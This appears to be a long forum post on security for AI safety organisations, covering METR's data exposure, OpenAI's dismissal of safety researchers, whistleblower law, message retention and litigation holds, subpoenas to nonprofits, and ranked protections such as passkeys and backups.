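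During the same period, METR itself accidentally put confidential output from sensitive models in a database behind one of its public services. The database was supposed to contain only data from models that weren't sensitive. An outsider could have reached the output through the flaw that an independent researcher reported, though METR believes the attackers didn't. METR has since separated its public services from its internal systems, so that a mistake in one shouldn't expose the other.

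METR already had barriers around its sensitive data, but they couldn't protect files stored outside them. A complaint can reach the wrong people just as easily if someone saves it in the general staff folder.

METR can at least pay for repairs, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. A nonprofit with five employees that accepted the same files might face the same attackers with no security team, so it should first ask whether it needs its own copy. If the lab lets the nonprofit read the files on the lab's computers, attackers could steal much less from the nonprofit.

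### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni. OpenAI said at the time that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact at OpenAI during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and on commitments between companies to keep AI models' reasoning readable. Wang, a program manager on the safety team, had co-led its work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

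On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to three groups that oversee safety at OpenAI. In it, they denied leaking to The Information, a news site that had reported on 1 September that OpenAI was using a new design whose reasoning was harder to monitor. They said they didn't know who had, and that they had no motive because the article had undermined their own work on getting companies to limit such designs.

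The letter describes each person's conduct separately. According to the letter, Korbak made every effort to follow OpenAI's policies "as they then stood", while the company was still writing its rules for an unprecedented investigation, and he needed to communicate closely with METR to build trust. Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI had told him in person, without details, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. He received nothing in writing.

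Balesni's work required him to talk to people at other organisations. According to the letter, he did this in discussion with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He wrote on X that in his exit call OpenAI said he talked too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he said he had never shared any.

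Wang's case, which has little to do with evaluators, began when an executive gave her access to their email so that she could help with recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked IT to remove it, but IT didn't, and she couldn't remove it herself. Her mail program mixed the executive's messages with her own, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access. She says OpenAI cited her access to the executive's email as the reason for her dismissal.

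OpenAI replied on 9 October that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and told ABC News and others that its work required a high degree of trust. In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, an unnamed research leader wrote that the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations to keep working with outside auditors, preserve the ability to monitor models, and let safety staff talk openly with other researchers.

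Forlini wrote that OpenAI also described a pattern of violations by the three but did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation. According to NPR, OpenAI said the mishandling "went beyond" their work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that this work was only part of the complaint. The two reports are hard to reconcile fully, and OpenAI's exact words to each reporter are not public.

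METR declined to comment to NPR. Nobody has publicly accused it of asking for anything improper. OpenAI had chosen to give METR access, and METR's report came out about five weeks before news of the dismissals.

### What isn't public

OpenAI has not said which policies the researchers broke, what information they shared, who received it, or whether they used email, chat, a shared document or word of mouth. It is unclear whether all three are accused of sharing something, since Wang's account is about reading a message. Korbak and colleagues mention a rumour about someone sharing a "board-level memo", but they call it a mistaken assumption and say OpenAI never raised it with them.

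The researchers' account is also incomplete. They explain why they talked to outsiders and what care they took, but do not list what they disclosed. They may be unable to if the details are still confidential.

Wang's story would be the easiest to check because OpenAI's records should show her requests to IT, the time she opened the email and her message to the executive. The other two cases depend more on what the rules were that month and who had approved what. The letter's statement that policies were "being developed in real time" could help either side, since an employee can't obey a rule that doesn't exist yet, but one who knows the rules are unfinished has a reason to ask before sending anything.

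The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. OpenAI had not publicly done so by 22 October, when METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents, carried out with help from a Redwood Research employee. The publication is weak evidence about how the two organisations get on now, because METR's summary gives only the publication date and much of the testing may have taken place before the dismissals.

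### If rules were broken, and if norms changed

If OpenAI is right, confidential material reached people who shouldn't have had it, probably through channels that also carried a lot of legitimate work. This can happen without bad intent. Someone allowed to answer METR's questions about one incident may have 40 messages to answer in a day, and the 31st may be about a different incident. If that person and their METR contact use the same chat for everything, neither has an obvious moment to stop and check.

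An evaluator that receives something unexpected can ask whether the sender had permission, avoid opening or forwarding it, and report it to an agreed contact at the company. Reporting it promptly can help the sender, who could lose their job, because a mistake reported the same day usually looks better than one investigators find later. It may still feel disloyal if the sender is a friend.

If the researchers are right that they followed the norms and the norms changed, they had little protection. It is hard to prove that a practice was common after being dismissed, because former employees can no longer open their work email and colleagues may be nervous about speaking up. A manager's verbal approval helps little if the manager remembers the conversation differently.

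OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that his alleged leak was a brainstorming document on safety and security. He said he had removed what he thought was sensitive and shared it with three outside researchers for feedback, which he described as normal at the company. This is only his account, but it gave anyone at OpenAI who heard it a reason to get written permission before sharing such documents outside the company.

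The researchers also suspect that OpenAI used the rules as a pretext to remove people it wanted gone. No public evidence proves or disproves this. Vague rules would make such a pretext easier to find, since nearly everyone who works with outsiders has probably broken one.

A short written agreement, one page for most collaborations, would help in all of these cases. It could name the people on each side, the kinds of material they may exchange, the one channel they should use, and someone who can approve exceptions quickly. It would slow some conversations, which is a loss when an investigation is urgent, but people would know in advance what they could safely say. The letter asks OpenAI for something similar, a clear statement of how employees may work with outside safety groups.

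If Wang's account is accurate, it shows that access nobody needs any more can harm the person who has it as well as the person whose messages are exposed. She was right to ask for removal, and whoever had granted the access should have checked that it was gone.

### Reporting a concern through the wrong channel

A whistleblower has a harder problem, because the company hasn't agreed to the disclosure and may search for its source. Using a work account is especially risky, because the employer usually controls the email and chat, and often the laptop, and may have records of who opened or downloaded a file. If only four people opened an obscure report in the week before it leaked, those records may be enough to identify the source, even if nobody reads the whistleblower's messages.

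At a small nonprofit, the person who administers the email and chat accounts may be the subject of a complaint or the subject's closest friend. A complainant should find out who can read mail sent to the complaints address before writing to it.

A forum message keeps the report off the employer's systems, but the forum's staff can technically open it and an intruder might copy it. A shared document can reveal who edits and comments on it, and its older versions may still contain names the writer has removed. Readers with permission to share it can also give others access. In either case, it is safer for the sender to begin by saying only that they have a confidential concern and asking how to send it, because a message without names or documents does less damage if it leaks.

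Whatever the channel, the recipient should ask which details would identify the source before passing anything on, including to a well-meaning colleague.

### Legal protections in 2026

The law protects some disclosures, but mostly those made to particular recipients.

| Law | Who is protected | Whom they can tell |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees of developers of the most advanced models whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a similar colleague with power to investigate |
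| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (US) | Mainly employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud or securities violations | Federal agencies, Congress, or a superior |
| Dodd-Frank Act (US) | People who report possible securities violations | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, volunteers and job applicants who report breaches of certain EU laws | Internal channels and public authorities; the public in limited cases |

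SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the whistleblower law that most closely fits staff of AI companies in California. It protects employees who report a concern if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or is creating a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported. These rules don't cover engineers whose jobs have nothing to do with safety incidents, but an older California law protects employees more generally when they report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities or a superior.

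US federal law has no equivalent written for AI. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in the Senate in May 2025, would protect people who report AI security flaws or dangers, but it does not appear to have become law. Employees therefore rely on finance laws, which help only if the danger also involves something like misleading investors. When Anthropic went public in November, its staff gained the protection that Sarbanes-Oxley gives to employees of listed companies. Dodd-Frank is stricter about who must receive the report, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that its protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC.

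Another federal law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act, protects people from liability for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. This protection would not cover posting the secret on LessWrong.

The EU's AI Act extends the Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the act from 2 August 2026. The EU's AI Office opened an online channel in November 2025 that accepts anonymous reports and lets the office ask the sender questions. The directive requires organisations with at least 50 workers to have an internal channel, which leaves out most AI safety nonprofits. The directive may not cover someone who works for an American company in San Francisco.

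An outside evaluator such as METR is not on any of these lists of recipients. An employee who gives it documents without the company's permission probably can't count on these laws for protection, even if the disclosure is useful. The laws also mostly help only after the company has retaliated. A fired employee can sue and perhaps win, but may spend a couple of years without the job.

### Getting help before making a report

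The most useful first step is to talk to a lawyer, from a personal device and account. *How to Stay Healthy and Well*, an EA Forum guide by someone who says an AI company's leader threatened them, recommends this even for people who have signed a nondisclosure agreement, because conversations with a lawyer are normally privileged. Its author isn't a lawyer, so the limits of that privilege are worth asking about at the first meeting.

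Large law firms repeatedly turned the author down because a senior executive had already consulted the firms, which created a conflict of interest. A client should therefore get written confirmation that a firm has no conflict before describing the case. Smaller firms may be easier to hire.

The guide recommends Signal for messages and a physical security key, instead of codes sent by text message, for important accounts. It also advises sources to agree in writing with a journalist on how the article will describe them. A journalist who promises to withhold a source's name still can't stop an employer from identifying the source by elimination.

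The guide also warns against too much secrecy. If only one person has the evidence, it can disappear when that person loses a laptop or gives up. The author gave an encrypted archive to some friends and its password to others, so that no friend could read it alone. This protects against loss, but it creates more copies, and handing over company documents may break the law even if the friends can't open them. A lawyer is usually a better holder for the second copy, and can advise whether the client is allowed to keep the first.

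AI company staff who aren't sure whether a problem is serious may not want to report it yet. The nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative set up a service called Third Opinion that lets them ask independent experts a question without revealing confidential information. The question has to be general enough not to identify the company, which is difficult when only a few companies build the most advanced models.

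## Should old messages and documents be deleted?

An intruder can't steal a message that no longer exists, and a court can't order anyone to hand it over. But deletion destroys records that people may need later, and it often misses some copies. LessWrong users argued about this in April 2026, in the comments on *Do not be surprised if LessWrong gets hacked*.

### Gwern's proposal

Gwern wanted LessWrong to limit how long it keeps private messages. The site would email users an export of their messages and delete all messages from before 2026 within a month. From then on, it would delete messages after a year of inactivity. Gwern compared a database that nobody clears out to a growing dump of radioactive waste.

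Gwern argued that emailing out copies of the messages would protect them, even though it creates new copies, because the big email providers are much more secure than LessWrong, respond faster to attacks, and get early access to the best AI models for finding flaws. The messages would also be spread across many separate accounts. If someone did break into all of Gmail, the disaster would be so large that few people would have time for the LessWrong messages.

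A colleague of RobertM's on the LessWrong team replied that users expect their messages to stay, and that someone who forgot about the site for a year or two would be very sad to come back and find them gone. The colleague avoids services that delete data. Gwern pointed out that the export dealt with this. The colleague had missed that part, but still found the plan too annoying, since a public leak seemed less than 5% likely. Gwern would rather have a website delete private messages than release them, and thought most of the other people in those conversations would agree.

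Another comment suggested a compromise in which the team would quickly carry out Gwern's plan if private messages leaked from various other platforms, or if the team came to think the risk was well above 5%. The colleague called something like that pretty reasonable.

The compromise works only if other platforms are breached first. Many of them have better defences than LessWrong, so LessWrong could easily be among the first breached. Deleting messages after a breach doesn't protect those a thief has already copied. The team could shorten the delay by building the export tool now and leaving only the decision for later.

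Gwern's plan also has a practical flaw. People often sign up with a work or university address and then change jobs. An emailed export could end up in an account that a former employer controls, and it could include messages the user wrote about that employer. Asking users to log in and download their messages would be safer.

### Why LessWrong rarely deletes on request

RobertM told users that, with rare exceptions, they can't have their data deleted. The site's features need nearly all of it, and engineers would need many months to change the code so that it could remove all of a person's data. They would also have to clear the backups, or a thief might still find the data there. RobertM also thought that most requests made out of fear of a breach would be mistakes. Many concern public posts, which other archives have usually copied already.

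Long-standing users can ask the team to delete a specific item if they have a compelling reason. For example, the team might agree to delete someone's private messages after giving the other people in those conversations time to save them. It doesn't promise to spend much staff time on these requests.

One commenter called the technical explanation a lame excuse. Somebody had already written code to delete a user's data to the standard of the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, and the team had accepted it into the site's software, although users apparently couldn't use it. The commenter added that the GDPR doesn't require a site to clear every backup immediately, as long as it eventually replaces the old ones. LessWrong could also remove names and other identifying details and leave the rest of the database intact. That would work well for votes but less well for messages, which often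 reveal who wrote them.

RobertM's other objection, that deletion has downsides for other people, is harder to answer. One commenter would be pretty annoyed to lose a conversation history because the other participant wanted it deleted. Another had 63 LessWrong links saved in text files, including one to a comment from 2010. This commenter urged the team not to delete published writing routinely, but didn't mind authors' names being removed.

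Public posts and private messages need different rules. Readers learn a lot from checking old predictions and arguments, and deleting a public post rarely makes it secret again. Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure considers anything on LessWrong except private messages fair game to copy elsewhere. The case for deleting private messages is much stronger, because hardly anyone outside a private conversation benefits from keeping it.

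### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, and the 5% is not the LessWrong team's estimate. Suppose a forum has a 5% chance of a breach each year, independent of other years. The chance of at least one breach in ten years is then about 40% (1 − 0.95^10). Suppose also that users write 1,000 private messages a year, and that any breach happens at the end of a year and exposes everything stored at that point.

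| | Keep everything | Delete after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one breach in ten years | 40% | 40% |
| Messages exposed by a breach at the end of year one | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Messages exposed by a breach at the end of year five | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Messages exposed by a breach at the end of year ten | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Average number exposed over the ten years | About 2,380 | 500 |

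Deletion doesn't make a breach less likely in this example, but it means a late breach exposes far fewer messages. The average in the last row counts each message once and includes the 60% of cases in which no breach happens. Deletion reduces this average nearly fivefold rather than tenfold, because some breaches come early, when the forum has few old messages to lose. For a single message written in the first year, deletion reduces the risk of exposure from 40% to 5%.

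The model treats all messages as equally sensitive, though perhaps only ten of the 10,000 could seriously hurt someone. Deleting older messages protects nobody if users wrote all ten last month, but it prevents nearly all the harm if the ten date from the student days of people who now run companies. Gwern's argument about users who later became important suggests that the old messages matter quite a lot.

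It also treats the messages as worthless to their owners. Suppose one user complains about someone's behaviour in year two, and another complains about the same person in year six. If the forum has deleted the first complaint, the second looks like an isolated incident.

The model's most optimistic assumption is that a deleted message is gone everywhere.

### Copies and backups

Deleting a message doesn't remove any copy or photo of it that the other person may have saved. For example, deleting a message from the EA Forum's database leaves the copy in the recipient's email. A recipient can also photograph a disappearing message on Signal before it vanishes.

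Backups are a bigger problem for the forums. A member of the LessWrong team was sure they had some "random old DB backups" somewhere, in cloud drives or on an old laptop. If the team purged its live database, anyone who got hold of a backup might still be able to read the deleted messages. Forgotten copies are also easier to steal unnoticed, because nobody is monitoring them.

Protecting a backup from destruction also makes it harder to delete old files from it. RobertM worried that ransomware gangs might start wiping their victims' online backups before demanding money, and knew of no ordinary consumer service that would stop a thief who had the owner's login. Some business storage services offer a lock that prevents anyone, including the owner, from deleting a file for a set period. This would stop the thief from wiping the backup, but a group that had promised to delete a job application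 couldn't delete the locked copy until the period ended.

One commenter recommended buying about five USB drives, dating each backup, always overwriting the oldest, and setting one drive aside every year or so as a permanent archive. If a group backed up monthly this way, a message it deleted today would disappear from the drives still in use after about five months, but could stay on an archived drive forever.

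A group that wants both backups and deletion can skip the permanent archive. It could also encrypt each drive with a separate key and destroy every copy of that key when the retention period ends, which makes the drive unreadable even if nobody remembers where it is. The commenter recommended encryption for a different reason, so that losing a drive wouldn't matter much.

### Nick Bostrom's old email

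In January 2023 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had introduced many people to AI risk, published an apology for a racist email he had sent about 26 years earlier to the Extropians, a mailing list for people interested in future technology. Bostrom said he had heard that somebody was searching the list's archives for embarrassing material, so he released the email himself.

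People could find Bostrom's email without hacking anything because he had sent it to a mailing list. Every subscriber received the message and could keep a copy, so emptying his own mailbox every year would not have made it disappear. In the mid-1990s he was a student with no particular reason to expect that strangers would later search through his messages.

The archive also preserved the email's context. Bostrom said he had apologised within 24 hours of sending it, and people could check such a claim only because the old messages had survived.

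### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

Lawsuits can also expose old messages. During discovery, when each side collects evidence, a party can send people who aren't being sued a subpoena, which is a legal demand for documents or testimony.

Several AI nonprofits learned this in 2025 because of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which he claimed that its leaders had unjustly enriched themselves by straying from its nonprofit mission (Legum, 2026, *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*). In early August 2025, OpenAI served subpoenas addressed to Encode, an AI safety nonprofit, and to Nathan Calvin, its general counsel (Krietzberg, 2025, *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield*). Encode had three full-time employees. Calvin says a sheriff's deputy came to the door as he and his wife sat down to dinner.

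The subpoena contained nine requests, which thezvi reproduced in *OpenAI #15* along with both sides' statements. Most concerned possible links to Musk, and some of these also named Meta. In the others, OpenAI went much further, asking for the name of every Encode funder, with dates and amounts, and all documents about OpenAI's own governance. It also wanted everything Calvin had about California's SB 53, which Encode supported and legislators were still debating. Calvin said the SB 53 request would have covered private texts and emails with legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees.

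Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog group called the Midas Project, received a similar demand at home in Oklahoma. He said complying would in practice have given OpenAI a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public the group had spoken to about the company's restructuring. By October 2025, at least seven nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI had received subpoenas, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

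Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called this a routine step. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk, and OpenAI wanted to know who was funding it and whether it was working with a competitor. Kwon said asking for "all" documents is standard language, which the two sides' lawyers then narrow. That doesn't really explain why OpenAI needed every document about a state bill to answer a question about Musk's money, though lawyers do often begin with wide requests. Calvin and Johnston both considered the demands intimidation.

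Calvin's side objected and did not hand over the private communications. Kwon confirmed that Calvin's lawyer had said some of the material didn't exist and had refused to provide other parts, and that discovery had since closed. So someone who is subpoenaed can often resist an excessive demand, but needs a lawyer to do it properly. Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life.

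If a nonprofit had routinely deleted old chats before any dispute began, its lawyer would have had less to search and argue over, and the names of former employees who had spoken in confidence might no longer have been there. Complete financial records, however, are useful to keep because they make it easier to support statements like Calvin's that Musk did not fund Encode.

### What the OpenAI lawsuits exposed

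Judges often restrict who may read the documents that one side in a lawsuit gives the other, but those documents can become public once somebody files them with the court or uses them at trial. Emails among OpenAI's founders became public this way in 2024, and Habryka posted a collection of them on LessWrong.

Precautions against leaks gave OpenAI's leaders little protection in court. In July 2025 a judge ordered the company to provide documents about Sam Altman's brief removal as chief executive, according to MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025). In October, co-founder Ilya Sutskever testified that he had feared a leak and so used a form of disappearing email to send independent board members a 52-page memo about Altman. Elon Musk's lawyers had a copy anyway and questioned Sutskever about it.

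Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI brought to light a journal kept by Greg Brockman, the company's president. In March 2026, a judge granted a request for the journal from people suing OpenAI over copyright, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported in *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). Two months later, the same judge ordered OpenAI to give them sworn testimony from the Musk case as well, including Altman's and Brockman's, according to MLex (2026). A jury had just rejected Musk's claims, as Tabios (2026) reports in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, but OpenAI's win did not make the material private again.

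Using a different account doesn't necessarily keep messages out of a case either. OpenAI argued that it had no control over its employees' private messages on X, partly because California law bars employers from asking for access to workers' social media, but the judge still required some of them to be produced, according to SDNY Blog. In his own case, Musk had to provide emails from the other companies where he was a senior executive, as Law360 reported in *Musk’s Business Emails Subject To Email Discovery In AI Suit* (2025). Many people in AI safety work for one group and advise two others, so a dispute at one could lead lawyers to ask for emails from the rest.

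Legal demands also tend to cover every kind of message. In a subpoena to OpenAI in August 2026, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) defined "communication" to include phone calls, meetings, handwritten notes and texts. End-to-end encryption makes no difference, because a person who is subpoenaed can read the Signal messages on their own phone and may have to hand them over.

### When deletion becomes illegal

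In the United States, anyone who reasonably expects to be involved in a lawsuit must keep the evidence relevant to it. The duty can begin before anyone files the suit, for example when a former employee's lawyer sends a letter threatening to sue. A group that isn't part of the dispute usually has no such duty until it receives a subpoena, and then it must keep whatever the subpoena covers.

Once a group expects a lawsuit, it has to keep any relevant records, which includes switching off automatic deletion for them. Lawyers call this a litigation hold. Without this rule, people with the most to hide would benefit most from destroying evidence. If a group loses electronic evidence through carelessness, a judge can order steps to repair the damage to the other side. If it destroyed the evidence deliberately to keep it from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to assume the evidence was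 unfavourable, or even decide the case against the group. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years.

During a lawsuit by the games company Epic, Google let employees decide whether to preserve chats that an ordinary setting would otherwise delete after 24 hours. In 2023 Judge James Donato found that Google had failed to keep evidence it should have kept. He told jurors they could infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google, and they ruled in Epic's favor.

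Answering an accusation of withholding evidence can be expensive, even if a court never upholds it. In July 2026, the New York Times and 16 other media organisations asked a court to punish OpenAI, which they accused of withholding evidence in their copyright cases, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That is only their side of the argument, but a small nonprofit would struggle to pay for a response to a similar accusation.

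A hold can also affect people who have nothing to do with the case. In May 2025 the judge in the copyright cases ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including many that users had deleted. The order lasted into the autumn. If a researcher discussed an unpublished draft with ChatGPT that summer and then deleted the conversation, OpenAI may have kept a copy for months.

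In November the judge also ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers 20 million conversations. OpenAI protested in a letter, quoted by Willison (2025), that courts don't let people suing Google dig through millions of users' private emails. The judge had already rejected its privacy arguments, because the conversations would have identifying details removed and a court order would limit their use, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*. Removing names may not hide the identity of a researcher whose unusual idea everyone in the field would recognise.

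A nonprofit can lawfully delete most old chats on a regular schedule, though tax, employment and other laws require it to keep certain records. A group that has cleared its chats every January for three years can easily explain why an old one is missing, but a group that starts the week after it gets a lawyer's letter probably can't, even if it had planned to for months. Someone on staff therefore needs to know how to turn off automatic deletion, and to do it the day the letter arrives.

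## Which protections do most for a small nonprofit?

Deleting old messages limits what an intruder can take but doesn't keep intruders out. Six cheap measures either make a break-in harder or limit the damage. A team of ten could adopt all of them for about $1,400 in the first year and perhaps a week of one person's time. The table ranks them by the strength of the evidence for them and the effort they take. The prices are rough estimates.

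| Measure | What it stops | What it doesn't stop | Cost for ten people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Passkeys or security keys | Fake login pages; guessed or stolen passwords | Malicious software that copies a session after login; theft of access keys | Passkeys are free; two security keys each cost about $600; half an hour per person |
| 2. Removing unused accounts and keys | Use of a leaked old key; access by former staff | Theft of a key that is still in use | Free; two hours every three months |
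| 3. Automatic updates | Attacks on flaws that already have a fix | Attacks on flaws without a fix; malicious updates | Free; some restarts |
| 4. Password manager | Guessed passwords; reuse of passwords stolen from another site | A person copying a password onto a fake page | About $600 a year |
| 5. Backups an intruder can't erase | Permanent loss of files to ransomware, sabotage or mistakes | Theft and publication of the files | About $200 for two drives; an hour a month |
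| 6. Device encryption | A thief reading a locked or switched-off laptop | A thief who takes the laptop unlocked; break-ins over the internet | Free on most devices; ten minutes each |

### What usually happens to charities

Small organisations mostly face phishing. In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), 28% of charities reported a breach or attack in the previous 12 months, and 25% reported phishing. More than half of the charities with any incident had experienced only phishing. Only about 1% reported an attempt to take over their website or accounts. At least half of the affected charities put the cost of their most disruptive incident at £0, and about one in twenty put it at £1,000 or more.

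Those figures are more reassuring about money than about confidential files, because they leave out attacks that nobody noticed, and the theft of a job candidate's references may not cost the charity anything. No comparable figures for think tanks seem to be public, but Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* warned in 2025 that China was expanding its attacks on nonprofits.

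Most phishing is meant to steal logins. Microsoft detected about 7.6 billion phishing emails between April and June 2026. Among those with a malicious payload, such as an attachment, 94% to 96% were designed to steal a login, and the rest to install malicious software. Yet only 38% of charities in the UK survey used two-factor authentication, so many of them could start by adopting it.

### Why a passkey fails safely on a fake page

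Setting up a passkey creates two linked keys. The website stores the public key, while the private key stays with the owner, on a device or in a password manager. A security key is a small USB device that does the same job and costs around $30. Logging in to Google with either takes four steps:

1. Google sends the browser a random number that it hasn't used before.
2. The browser checks the address of the page and looks for a passkey that belongs to that address.
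3. The owner approves the login, for example with a fingerprint, and the device uses the private key to sign the random number together with the address.
4. Google checks the signature with the public key.

Now suppose the page is a copy of Google's at a slightly different address. The attackers can get a genuine random number from Google and pass it on, but at step 2 the browser finds no passkey for the fake address and won't let one site use another's passkey. The login therefore fails, even if the owner suspects nothing. If the attackers did get a signature for the fake address, Google would reject it because the address was wrong.

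A typed login code isn't tied to a website's address. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) points out that an app that generates codes can't detect which site the person is visiting. The person has to check the address, but in a phishing attack they have already been fooled into trusting the fake site. TA419, the group that impersonated AI policy experts, got past one-time codes this way.

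If an account with a passkey still accepts a password and code, attackers can get in by using a fake login page to tell the user that passkeys aren't working and ask for the password and code instead. Passkeys also don't help when somebody logs in to the real site and then lets a malicious app read their documents.

Once everyone has two passkeys or security keys, a team should therefore turn off the weaker login methods, starting with its administrators' accounts. People need a spare because they may lose the first or leave it at home. In one experiment described in Google's *New research* (2019), 38% of users didn't have access to their phone when the login required it.

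### Google's study of real break-in attempts

Doerfler and colleagues looked back at attempts to break into Google accounts between February and May 2018. Google asked for extra proof of identity when a login looked suspicious, and the researchers counted how often the attackers failed to provide it. The sample contained 300,000 checks on bots, 50,867 on people using passwords stolen by phishing, and 453 on attackers who targeted particular people.

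| Extra proof | Bots stopped | Bulk phishing stopped | Targeted attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the place of the last login | 100% | 10% | Too few cases |
| Code sent by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Code from an app | 100% | 94% | Too few cases |
| Tapping "yes" on a phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Security key | 100% | 100% | Both of two |

Even weak checks stopped bots, but targeted attackers got past a texted code about a quarter of the time. Google found that hackers for hire, who charged about $750 per account, sometimes kept trying for more than a month. Texted codes would stop all of four independent attempts only about a third of the time. The researchers think phone prompts did better because they show the login's location and device type, which gives the owner a reason to refuse.

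The perfect score for security keys depends on few cases. A protection that stopped only half of targeted attacks would still have a one in four chance of stopping both attacks in a sample of two. For bulk phishing, the margin of error was 28 percentage points, which suggests a sample of about a dozen. Five of the seven authors also worked for Google, which sells security keys. The way keys check a site's address is a better reason to trust them than these results.

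The study is also old, and typed codes have probably become less effective since. Criminals can now rent services that relay logins. Microsoft linked one such service to an average of 15.1 million phishing messages a month in the second half of 2025. After Microsoft disrupted it in March 2026, the volume fell by 92%, and no other service had replaced it at that scale by June.

According to a newer figure from Microsoft, two-factor authentication can block over 99% of attacks on logins, especially if it resists phishing. Help Net Security's *What Microsoft’s 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement* reports that more than 97% of such attacks just guess passwords. Almost any second factor would stop those, so the 99% figure is a good reason to turn on two-factor authentication but doesn't help much in choosing between a passkey and a texted code.

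### The other five measures

Removing unused accounts and keys comes second because it is free and because criminals have already stolen access keys from this community twice. LessWrong's stolen key was an old one that nobody had cancelled.

For the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked security experts to rate 44 ways of stealing valuable AI ideas. The experts thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords and keys, wrong settings, and former employees. At a small nonprofit, one person can keep a list of every account, administrator and access key, and review it every three months. If nobody recognises a key, the team can switch it off and see whether anything breaks.

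Automatic updates matter because criminals go on using old flaws for years. From 2015 to 2018, one ransomware gang was still using flaws dating from 2010 to 2012, and it reportedly earned $5.9 million (RAND, 2024). The breach of LastPass, a password manager company, began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer, although a fix had been available for more than two years. Staff who work on their own laptops therefore need automatic updates there too.

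Using one password on 30 sites is riskier than using a password manager, even though the thieves in that breach also copied customers' encrypted passwords. With a reused password, a breach at any one site exposes the accounts on the other 29.

A password manager gives each site a long random password and normally fills it in only at the address where the owner saved it. For sites that don't support passkeys, this offers some protection against fake pages, unless the owner copies the password across by hand. The manager itself needs a long password and, if possible, a security key.

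Backups rank lower because ransomware affects only about 1% of charities a year in the UK survey, though losing every file could force a small group to close. In the same survey, 57% of charities backed up their data to a cloud service. A cloud backup protects them if a laptop breaks, but an intruder with an administrator's login may be able to delete the backup along with the originals.

Nobody can delete files over the internet from an unplugged drive. With two drives used in alternate months, one is always unplugged. Someone should also try restoring a few files now and then, because people often discover too late that a backup doesn't work.

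Device encryption comes last mainly because a stolen laptop usually exposes one person's files rather than everybody's. Many recent phones and computers already have it on, so most people only need to check the setting. They should save the recovery code somewhere other than the laptop, or they may lock themselves out of their files.

### Phishing training

The best evidence suggests that staff training does very little, though many organisations would put it near the top of the list. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health. Over eight months in 2023, 19,789 employees received fake phishing emails, normally one a month, drawn from ten different messages.

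The organisation had randomly divided the employees into five groups. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link saw a training page. The training ranged from general tips to interactive questions about the email they had just fallen for. Anyone in the control group who clicked saw only an error message.

Trained employees clicked on phishing emails 1.7 percentage points less often on average than untrained ones. The message mattered far more. An email about their Outlook password got 1.8% of people to click, while one about holiday policy got 30.8%. About 9% fell for fake shared documents, which AI safety researchers might well open. By the end, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. The compulsory yearly security course didn't seem to help, since people who had just taken it clicked about as often as people who were overdue for it.

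These differences between messages can also lead a company to conclude wrongly that its training works. If it sends the holiday email in January and the Outlook email in June, clicks will fall sharply even if nobody has learned anything. The company can detect this error only by comparing trained people with untrained ones.

A small improvement per person helps a team even less. If each of ten people independently has a 31% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one of them does is about 98%. Cutting each person's chance by 1.7 percentage points lowers the team's chance to about 97%.

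More than half of the visits to the training pages ended within ten seconds. People who completed the interactive version were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

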